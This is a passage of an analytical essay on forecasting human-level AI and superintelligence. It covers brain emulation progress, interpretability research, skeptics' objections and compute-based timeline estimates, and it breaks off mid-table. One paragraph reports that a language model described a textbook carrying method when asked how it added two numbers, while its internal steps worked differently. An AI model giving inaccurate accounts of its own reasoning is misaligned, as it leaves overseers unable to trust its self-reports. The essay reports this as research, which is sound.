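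Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome, and had only used it to estimate how complex the design was. He added that the brain contains a great deal of repetition. In the cerebellum, for instance, one module with four types of neuron occurs about ten billion times. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that neurons of the same type differ in their shapes and connections, and that the differences matter. He also argued that the size of a seed puts no upper limit on the complexity of what grows from it, just as the number of transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show that all the software people run on it is simple.

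Kurzweil had already accepted part of this. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that a description of the brain's connections would contain a million times as much information as the genome. He explained that the genome specifies processes that start with a lot of randomness and organize themselves as a person encounters the world. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) makes the similar point that the visual cortex needs images to develop and the language areas need language.

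The two men were therefore partly arguing about different things. Myers was right that a finished brain is far more complex than its genome. But someone who wants to build an intelligent machine may only have to specify the starting point, as a genome does, and let the machine learn the rest from experience. Engineers now routinely build large language models this way. The program that defines and trains one can be a few thousand lines long, but GPT-3, a model from 2020, contained 175 billion adjustable numbers, and training set their values using a huge quantity of text.

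The genome argument is still little help in estimating when machine superintelligence might arrive, because a short program can be extremely hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million possible programs of 25 million bytes, and evolution took a very long time to arrive at a genome that produces human beings. The calculation also leaves out the living cell that reads the genome, without which the 25 million bytes would do nothing.

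### What brain scientists can do now

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is a thorough survey of how close anyone is to understanding or copying a brain. It reviews progress on five animals. Whole brain emulation means running a brain on a computer by copying its structure and simulating its parts. It requires a map of the connections between neurons, recordings of the neurons' activity, and a model that combines the two.

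| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing individual connections | What the models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | The whole nervous system, in several worms | Crawl, and steer toward a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | The whole brain, with checking unfinished | Hold position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | The whole brain | Predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming |
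| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter, or 0.2 percent of the brain | Imitate pieces of cortex, with many connections inferred |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, or less than a millionth of the brain | Test whether computers can handle a simulation of that size |

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the strongest evidence that most of the work of modeling a nervous system remains after its wiring has been mapped. The worm has 302 neurons by the traditional count. John White and colleagues published a map of them in 1986, after a 15-year project. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Forty years later, nobody has a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behavior.

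One reason is that the map shows which neurons touch, but not what they do to each other. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the map suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any synapse. Two worms of the same age can also differ in up to 40 or 50 percent of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much this matters for a model.

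OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. BAAIWorm, a more advanced model from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. It moves in a realistic zigzag. But its builders could compare only five of the simulated neurons with direct electrical recordings of real ones, and had to infer the properties of the rest.

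Quentin Simeon and colleagues tried the opposite approach in 2024, training artificial neural networks to predict the activity of a worm's neurons without modeling any biology. Using recordings of 284 worms, they could predict roughly 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from the trend in the errors that predicting about nine times as far ahead would require recordings of some 8,400 worms.

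Progress on the fruit fly has been faster. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's entire brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues then turned it into a simulation in which each neuron simply adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. It is surprising that such a crude model works at all, and its success suggests that for some behaviors the wiring diagram contains most of the important information. But the behaviors they tested, feeding and grooming, are simple reflexes, and the model doesn't learn.

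In 2025, the MICrONS collaboration published a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample of about the same size, people have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

Recording brain activity is further behind than mapping. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The nearest attempts covered about 80 percent in the zebrafish larva and half in the worm, mostly with methods too slow to detect individual pulses. The most recorded in a mouse is about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of its brain.

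These figures support the skeptics' premise that nobody is close to understanding or copying a human brain, but they are more mixed evidence for the complexity brake. Since 2008, the rate at which scientists can record information from neurons has risen about a hundredfold, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Mapping the neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 each, or $86 billion at the $1 each that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects for 2030.

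AI has removed one obstacle to brain mapping that looked immovable a few years ago. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that having people correct the software's mistakes in the map would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better software has since cut the most important errors by a factor of ten or more. Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that corrections cost about as much as the images, at least for samples of a cubic millimeter.

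Kurzweil was right that the tools would improve exponentially, but understanding has not kept up with them, as Allen and Greaves predicted. The Allen Institute, which Allen founded to study the brain, is more hopeful than he was. Its *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes emulating a human brain as a matter of "when, not if", though probably a few decades away.

### Copying without understanding

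Shortly after Allen and Greaves's article, Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. A monk can copy a book in a language he can't read, and perhaps engineers could likewise copy a brain without learning Horgan's neural code or anything else about how thoughts arise.

A monk copying a manuscript has to know that the letters matter and the stains on the parchment don't. Nobody knows which details of the brain matter in this way. Besides neurons and synapses, an emulation might need to include hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, hundreds of signaling chemicals, or the positions of individual proteins. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this problem, arguing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching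 the Singularity* picks out.

Learning is probably the largest gap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with help from a language model, distinguishes the rules by which a neuron responds to signals from the rules by which its connections change. Scientists know the response rules, which act within milliseconds, fairly well. Connections change over hours or days, so working out those rules would require watching the same synapses over time, but the methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the brain. An emulation without the rules for changing connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory. The memo concludes that human-level AI will probably arrive before anyone emulates a human brain.

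Cannon was right that copying a brain takes less knowledge than explaining one. But copying one still takes much more knowledge than anyone has, so it is not an easy way around the skeptics' argument. The outlook is better for small animals. The website of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

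### Neuroscientists and a video game chip

Most people who work on brain emulation believe they mainly lack data. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tested whether data would be enough by analyzing the MOS 6502, the type of chip used in early Atari consoles, as if it were a brain. Engineers designed the chip, so they know exactly how it works. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran three games, which gave them a complete wiring diagram and a perfect recording of every part. Neuroscientists have nothing like this for any animal.

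Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by studying animals in which it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling many of the transistors made no difference, and disabling many others stopped all three games, but disabling some stopped only one. Those transistors weren't specific to that game. Each does a small, general job, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happened to depend on it where the others didn't. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might have concluded that she had found the transistors responsible for Donkey Kong.

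They also looked for transistors whose activity tracked what was on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to particular images. They found some that seemed to follow the brightness of the latest dot, although these transistors had no direct role in producing it. Other methods also found real patterns, but none of the methods revealed how the chip's transistors formed logic gates, or how the gates formed larger units such as adders and registers.

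Some of these methods could work better on brains, which are very different from microprocessors. A brain usually survives the loss of a single neuron, whereas a chip may fail when one transistor does. But the experiment is a good reason to doubt that complete maps and recordings would be enough to explain the brain. It strengthens the premise that we will be slow to understand the brain even if we collect the data quickly.

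### Building what nobody understands

The premises about brain science have therefore held up well, and the skeptics would have a strong case if human-level AI depended on brain science. The weak point in their argument is the claim that it does. The list of three routes is hard to dispute if taken literally, because "an equivalent built from scratch" covers any machine that isn't a copy. But Allen and Greaves needed the stronger claim that people who build from scratch must first understand cognition.

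Engineers have since made most of their progress without such understanding. Neuroscience inspired the networks they use, but they didn't need to know how the brain uses language. They start with a network of simple units whose connections have random strengths, and give it an example, such as the beginning of a sentence. The network predicts the next word. A standard procedure then calculates how each connection contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After training on trillions of words, the network can write essays and computer programs, although nobody has programmed in the rules of grammar or an explanation of how people think.

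Biology supplies another example. When Myers attacked Kurzweil in 2010, he pointed out that nobody could yet work out how a protein folds from its sequence, and that this was only the first step toward simulating a brain. Ten years later AlphaFold, a neural network that DeepMind trained on known proteins, could predict the final shapes of most proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It gave scientists the answers without a theory of how the folding happens. (Myers had also predicted that no computer would be able to derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence by 2020, and he was right about that.)

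Allen and Greaves's comparison with a bird can be used against their argument. It shows why simulating a bird is difficult, but the Wright brothers flew without simulating one. Similarly, a machine may not need to work as a brain does to do intellectual work.

Machines have gained some abilities without our understanding how the brain produces them, but a skeptic may still believe that some remaining ability depends on something only brains do. Learning a new skill from very little experience is a plausible candidate, and it was one of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's main doubts. The skeptic might be right, but she has to name the ability and explain why training won't produce it, because "we don't understand the brain" would have been an equally strong objection to the abilities machines already have.

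### What ignorance does to a date

In a comment on Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky accused him of mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Yudkowsky argued that a problem always feels hard to people who can't solve it. He contrasted AI with building a star out of hydrogen. Astronomers know what that takes, so they know a shortcut is unlikely, but he said nobody knows this about AI. He added that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away.

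Those two examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yudkowsky chose technologies that worked. Fusion power has also looked decades away for a long time, and it was. But his main point is correct, and some arithmetic makes it clearer. Suppose four forecasters each give a median, which is the number of years within which they think human-level AI is as likely as not to arrive, and a range that they are about two-thirds sure contains the right answer. The table assumes that their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale, so that half the median and twice the median are equally likely.

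| Median | Two-thirds range | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 33 to 75 years | 1 percent | 96 percent |
| 50 years | 12.5 to 200 years | 25 percent | 69 percent |
| 500 years | 333 to 750 years | Practically zero | 0.004 percent |
| 500 years | 125 to 2,000 years | 1 percent | 12 percent |

If two forecasters both give a median of 50 years for the arrival of superintelligence, the less certain one will give a lower probability that it arrives within a century, but a much higher probability that it arrives within 20 years. Greater uncertainty shifts probability from the middle toward both ends, which makes arrival more likely by a date before the median and less likely by a date after it.

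Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia is roughly equivalent to a median of 500 years. To put the probability for the next century far below 1 percent, he would have to be confident that his guess was right to within a factor of about two. But he had just argued that nobody could know such a thing. In his own comparison, even the greatest mathematicians could not usefully judge how far they were from the top of the mountain. If he had no idea whether the answer was 125 years or 2,000, he should have given human-level machines about a 12 percent chance within a century, slightly above the lower limit that Nielsen proposed three years later.

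Allen and Greaves's argument has a similar problem. They relied on the observation that breakthroughs don't arrive when people predict them, but that means breakthroughs can come early as well as late.

Ignorance can lower the probability at every date in one way, by leaving open the possibility that human-level AI will never arrive. Someone who gives that a 20 percent chance should multiply every figure in the table by 0.8. This makes little difference unless she is nearly certain that human-level AI will never arrive, and ignorance can't justify that certainty either.

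Skeptics have a better argument if they can show that surprises in a field usually make its problems look harder. Suppose that for 50 years, each discovery about intelligence had revealed two further problems. A forecaster should then expect more hidden problems and choose a later median. The complexity brake is an argument of this kind, and the worm is good evidence for it, since scientists kept finding that they needed more than the wiring diagram. But this argument relies on a track record, not on ignorance, and the track record is from brain science. In AI, researchers have been surprised in both directions. Self-driving cars took much longer than their makers expected, while a single training method produced a wide range of language abilities that few people foresaw.

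### Machines that nobody understands either

People can build AI by training it without being able to explain the brain, but they can't fully explain the resulting machines either. Researchers can study a network much more easily than neuroscientists can study a brain, because they can read every number in it, record every unit, change any connection and rerun the same moment as often as they like. But reading the numbers doesn't explain what the network is doing, just as Jonas and Kording's perfect recordings of a chip didn't explain how it worked.

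Researchers can sometimes work out how a trained network does its task. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it represented each number as an angle and added two numbers by combining rotations, a method no one had programmed into it. Their explanation was close to complete, but the network was tiny and did only one task.

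Large networks are much harder to understand. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, traced how one of its smaller language models arrived at particular answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one, so researchers can't simply ask a model how it works. The team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those covered only part of what was happening.

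Not understanding the brain matters for forecasts because people can extend a trend with confidence only if they know what produces it. A visitor from a planet without seasons who measured the temperature in Chicago every week from January to July would find a clear upward trend. If she extended it far enough, she would predict that Lake Michigan will boil. A second visitor who insisted in March that the warming was about to stop would also be wrong, because like the first, she wouldn't know that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons.

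The clearest trend in AI is that language models make smaller errors in predicting text as engineers give them more computing power, data and connections. Jared Kaplan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020, and some of their curves were smooth over a more than ten-million-fold range. But the curves show only average error, and nobody has a theory for predicting a model's abilities from its error. Extending the curves to superintelligence therefore means assuming that new abilities will keep appearing. Skeptics who are sure that the networks only recombine what they have read, and so must stop short of human level, are also making a claim about the networks' inner workings that nobody can yet check.

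Knowing how a network gets its answers would help settle this. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well on familiar subjects, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, and the difference appears only when conditions change. Forecasts of superintelligence concern conditions that no existing system has met.

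The same gap affects self-improvement, the second event in Nielsen's sequence. Good assumed that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but people improve today's networks largely by trying changes and seeing what works. A machine that understood its own workings no better than its makers did would have to do the same. It would need to run many experiments, and training a large network can take months on expensive hardware, so its improvement might be steady instead of explosive. But trial and error has worked well for human researchers, and a machine with enough computers could run far more trials at once. It might also work out how trained networks do what they do, which human researchers have failed to do.

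## The brain as proof of possibility and as a measure of computing power

We can draw two conclusions from the brain without knowing how it works. It is a physical object that thinks, so such objects are possible, and perhaps people could build one. It also runs on a limited number of cells and about 20 watts, so we can estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match it. Enthusiasts have used the brain's existence to argue that human-level AI is possible, and its size to estimate when people might build it.

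### From brains to machines

Chalmers spelled out what the argument from the brain's existence has to assume. One version goes by way of emulation:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, unless something stops them, there will be human-level AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that obey laws, which every other organ appears to be. "Before long" means within centuries. Disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention might stop people.

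His other version, which doesn't involve copying, is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Chalmers suggested adding that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who believes it needed divine help or extraordinary luck can see which premise to reject.

The main way to deny that the brain is a machine is to claim that a nonphysical mind affects it in ways no machine could imitate. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim. He adds that nobody can regard the matter as entirely settled while people know so little about the brain.

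Both versions stop at human level, because nobody has ever seen a superintelligent brain. Going further requires assuming that humans are not already near the limit of possible intelligence. Chalmers thought it unlikely that humans are near that limit, but he noted that emulation alone would not get past human level, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Engineers would have to run the copies faster, run many together, or modify them. Credence that superintelligence is possible in principle should therefore be slightly lower than credence that human-level AI is.

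### Why evolution always seems to have succeeded

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. He thought several examples of animal intelligence should make us very confident of building it soon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this reasoning. Intelligent beings would find that evolution had produced them whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so our own evolution doesn't by itself show how likely intelligence is to evolve.

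This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were a random member of the group of observers she belongs to. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also treat her own existence as evidence for theories in which many observers exist.

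In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A woman wakes up in one of the rooms. Before she sees its number, she should consider heads and tails equally likely under self-sampling, but tails 100 times as likely under self-indication. She then sees that she is in room 7. Under self-sampling, she should now be 99 percent sure of heads, because a random person in the larger group would probably have had a higher number. Under self-indication, this evidence for heads cancels the earlier odds in favor of tails, so the two are equally likely.

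The two rules give just as sharply different answers about evolution. Under self-sampling, the fact that we evolved doesn't help us decide whether intelligence is common or extremely rare. Self-indication makes the common case about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, which would outweigh any biological evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will distrust a principle that settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence. Self-indication also implies that anyone who gives any probability to a universe with infinitely many people like her must be certain that she lives in one. Someone who started with a 50 percent probability that intelligence evolves easily, and who can't choose between the rules, might average their answers and arrive at about 75 percent.

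The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors, so intelligence in other lineages is still evidence of how easily it evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of us. A crow named Betty, for example, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. Getting from a primitive nervous system to an animal this clever therefore probably doesn't take extraordinary luck. But nervous systems and human-level intelligence each evolved only once, so either step could still be extremely unlikely.

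Timing is another clue to how many hard steps evolution needed to produce intelligence. Suppose there were n of them, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the few planets where all n happened in time, the proportion that finished as early as the Earth did is roughly (t/T)ⁿ, where t is the 4.5 billion years it took here and T is the roughly 5.6 billion years from the Earth's formation until the Sun makes it uninhabitable. With seven hard steps, the proportion is about a fifth. With 100, it is less than one in a billion, so there were probably only a few. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step took place in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But if there had been no hard steps, it would be odd for intelligence to have arrived so late.

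A weaker form of the evolutionary argument still holds. Evolution probably didn't need a long series of extremely unlikely events to turn simple nervous systems into human brains, which is some reason to think that engineers don't need one either. But the first nervous system may itself have been extremely unlikely to evolve.

### Penrose and non-computable thought

Other critics deny that a machine could do what the brain does, however the brain arose. Roger Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas based their denial on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent system of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lays out how a critic can apply this theorem to the mind. For any machine that supposedly captures everything a mathematician can know about a certain class of statements, Gödel's method yields a statement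 of that class that the machine can't prove if it makes no mistakes. The mathematician, who trusts the machine, can see that the statement is true, so she knows something the machine can't prove. Since this works for every machine, the critic concludes that no machine captures everything she can know.

The mathematics is correct, but the argument assumes that the mathematician never endorses a false statement, or at least that she is justified in trusting that the machine never does. Real mathematicians make mistakes. A machine that reproduced a real mathematician's reasoning would make the same mistakes, so she would be wrong to trust it.

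Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can reproduce. Chalmers replied that even if this is true, the brain is still a physical system. If evolution could build something that uses such processes, people might be able to as well, and the result would be human-level AI even though it wasn't an ordinary computer. It is also unclear how much intellectual work depends on these processes. A machine that could do all the mathematics people actually do would be a human-level mathematician, even if there were some statement about itself that it could never prove.

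### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they agree that the brain is physical. They also accept that a computer could simulate a system if someone supplied the right equations and starting conditions. But they deny that anyone could ever supply these for a brain, which they estimate has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and which constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings.

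This is a good objection to part of Chalmers's case, because he supported his second premise by saying that people can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as they like. It is a weaker objection to emulating the brain at the level of neurons, if that level of detail turns out to be enough.

Their objection to machines that learn depends on a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average over many individuals. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over a large crowd, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical player gets as many bad rounds as good ones, and one of each leaves her with 1.5 × 0.6, or 90 percent, of what she had. She therefore loses about 5 percent a round,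 although the crowd's average would have led her to expect a gain.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never settles into a fixed pattern. A machine that learns from examples relies on new situations resembling the old ones. If they don't, it may perform badly even if its training error was low.

A system can perform well without a guarantee that it will, and people have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with a world that nobody can model, and evolution produced it without a model. They concede that a large enough neural network can represent very complicated behavior, but they doubt that a stable pattern exists for training to find. Yet whatever lets a brain cope with new situations has to be stable enough to last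 a lifetime, and they haven't shown that training could never produce something that does the same job.

### Van Rooij and colleagues on learning

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that human-like AI is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer who receives examples of situations paired with what people did in them. She has to find a program, within a length limit, that behaves as people do noticeably more often than chance. The proof links her task to a second one, which is to decide whether a short program can predict a set of paired data perfectly or no short program can do better than guessing. Computer scientists consider this second task intractable. An efficient method for the engineer's task could be used to solve the second task efficiently too, so no such method exists.

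Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof. The proof requires the engineer's method to succeed on data from any source that a computer can efficiently sample, but she only needs it to work on human behavior, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always follow the rules. A method could do well on human behavior and still fail on, say, the output of a code designed to look random.

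Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that machines already do. Replacing "human behavior" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs years ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. He notes that he has not proved that human-like behavior is learnable. Anyone who wants to repair the proof will have to define "human-like" precisely and allow for methods with built-in assumptions that happen to suit the task, as some networks have for images.

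### How sure an objector has to be

Suppose a person would give human-level AI within a century a probability of p if an objection is wrong and r if it is right. If her credence in the objection is k, the formula that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments gives an overall probability of (1 − k)p + kr. This is below 10 percent only if k is greater than (p − 0.1)/(p − r). The value of r depends on how much the objection rules out. Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence, so r is zero. Penrose leaves open the possibility of a device that uses the same physics as the brain, or a computer that does the work in another way, so the table sets r at 5 percent. The intractability proof covers only learning from examples of human behavior, so the table sets r at 8 percent. The last two values are only illustrations.

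| Objection | Credence needed if p is 30 percent | If p is 50 percent | If p is 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | 67 percent | 80 percent | 88 percent |
| Penrose | 80 percent | 89 percent | 93 percent |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | 91 percent | 95 percent | 97 percent |

If r is 10 percent or more, no credence in the objection is high enough, and r could easily be that high for Penrose's and van Rooij's objections. Someone might be certain that the brain uses non-computable physics and still give machines a 10 percent chance of matching it within a century.

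It is hard to see how anyone could reach these levels of confidence, whether 95 percent in a conclusion whose published proof has a gap or 80 percent in an argument that moves from "no guarantee" to "never". The objections matter most to someone who already has other doubts. A person who puts p at 30 percent because of cost, war or regulation needs to be only two-thirds confident in Landgrebe and Smith's argument.

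A skeptic could also combine objections. With p at 50 percent, the skeptic would need a credence of only about 42 percent in each of three independent objections that each ruled out human-level AI completely. But these three are harder to combine, because Penrose denies that thinking is computation, whereas van Rooij and colleagues find it useful to treat thinking as computation. A person drawn to one of these views has some reason to doubt the other.

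### Possibility without a date

The brain is proof that human-level intelligence is possible, but a forecaster can't use it to judge whether human-level AI will take 20 years or 2,000. Birds were the same kind of proof for flight, and they were as good a proof in 1000 BC as in 1900. Someone who reasoned from them in either year would have been right that flight was possible but would have had no idea how long it would take people to achieve it.

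Chalmers's arguments apply to the next few centuries only because the second premise of each includes the words "before long". He defended those words by pointing to the general progress of science and the advantage of foresight over blind selection. These are reasonable grounds for optimism, but they are not part of the proof. He also acknowledged that every route to AI had turned out to be surprisingly difficult.

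Many skeptics accept the brain as proof that machine intelligence is possible but doubt other claims about it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AGI is possible, and even likely eventually, but they estimate only a 0.4 percent chance that AGI, by their demanding definition, will arrive by 2043. Thorstad says his reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion don't imply that one is physically impossible.

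If engineers planned to repeat evolution on a computer, they could estimate a date for doing so from the amount of computing it would take. To calculate that amount, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons, and raised the figure to 10²⁵ to allow for all other animals. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per simulated second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would therefore take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹, or 10³⁷, operations per second. Allowing for cruder and more detailed simulations of neurons, they gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴.

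The fastest computer at the time managed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computing power at a given price was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would add 15 zeros and just about reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could surely avoid much of evolution's waste, since evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and much of it went into traits like resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which makes the calculation nearly useless for choosing a date.

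### Counting the brain's operations

Reproducing what a single brain does would take much less computing power than reproducing the whole of evolution. Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs per second. Researchers at Vinge's 1992 workshop disagreed about the brain's computing power by a factor of up to ten million, and careful estimates still differ by large factors.

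*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares four ways to estimate the answer. The method Carlsmith trusts most is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. A simple version starts from the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in a human brain. If each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the range Carlsmith finds plausible.

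Most of the uncertainty is in the last step, because it depends on which details of the brain matter, the same question that delays emulation. Someone who thinks that much of what happens inside a synapse or a neuron matters will arrive at a much higher figure.

Carlsmith's other methods provide rough checks. One starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. He gives this less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing. Another method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If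 every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith doesn't regard this limit as certain, but he thinks the computing power needed to match the brain is unlikely to exceed it. He had not checked his remaining method, which infers computing capacity from how much information the brain's parts send each other.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent. He warned that he was a philosopher by training, that there was no consensus in neuroscience, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him might lean toward low figures.

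Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's central figure. In 2020, a computer chip that performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $10,000. At that price, enough chips to match Carlsmith's figure would have cost about $100,000, and enough to match theirs would have cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how much computation the brain performs, whereas Carlsmith estimated how much would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does, perhaps more efficiently. Both allowed for large errors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times their figure for the brain, a range that includes the upper part of Carlsmith's.

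The disagreement greatly affects the least likely of their ten factors, the 16 percent chance that running AGI will cost less than $25 an hour. They estimated that today's hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected at most a 100-fold improvement within 15 years. That leaves a 1,000-fold gap, so AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed less than a thousandth of the brain's operations. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of this is about 17 percent, close to their 16 percent. Centering the same curve on an estimate 100,000 times lower, near Carlsmith's, raises the chance to about 74 percent. That alone would raise their overall probability from 0.4 percent to nearly 2 percent, and needing fewer chips and power stations would raise it further.

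Even a correct estimate of the brain's computing power would not be enough to predict when machine superintelligence might be built. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 400 times what Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain, but nobody knew how to program it to do what a brain does.

### How Cotra turned operations into dates

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for the missing software. Engineers now produce software by training networks, which takes far more computation than using them. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took a billion times as many to train. If a forecaster can estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine as capable as a brain, she can estimate when someone will be able to afford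 it.

Cotra's 2020 report used what she called biological anchors to estimate how much computation would be needed to train the machine. Scott Alexander describes the method in a retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra made several guesses, each based on something in biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the machine would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another used all the computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She took a weighted average of the guesses, then projected when the available computing power would reach the required amount, given larger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

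In Alexander's account, AI had about twelve orders of magnitude in computing power to go in 2020. The next table shows how long that would take at three constant growth rates, and how much longer it would take if the brain turned out to need 100,000 times as much computation and training needs rose in proportion.

| Growth in effective computing power | Years to cover the distance | Extra years if the brain needs 100,000 times more |
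|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 6.7 years (cheaper chips only) | 80 | 34 |
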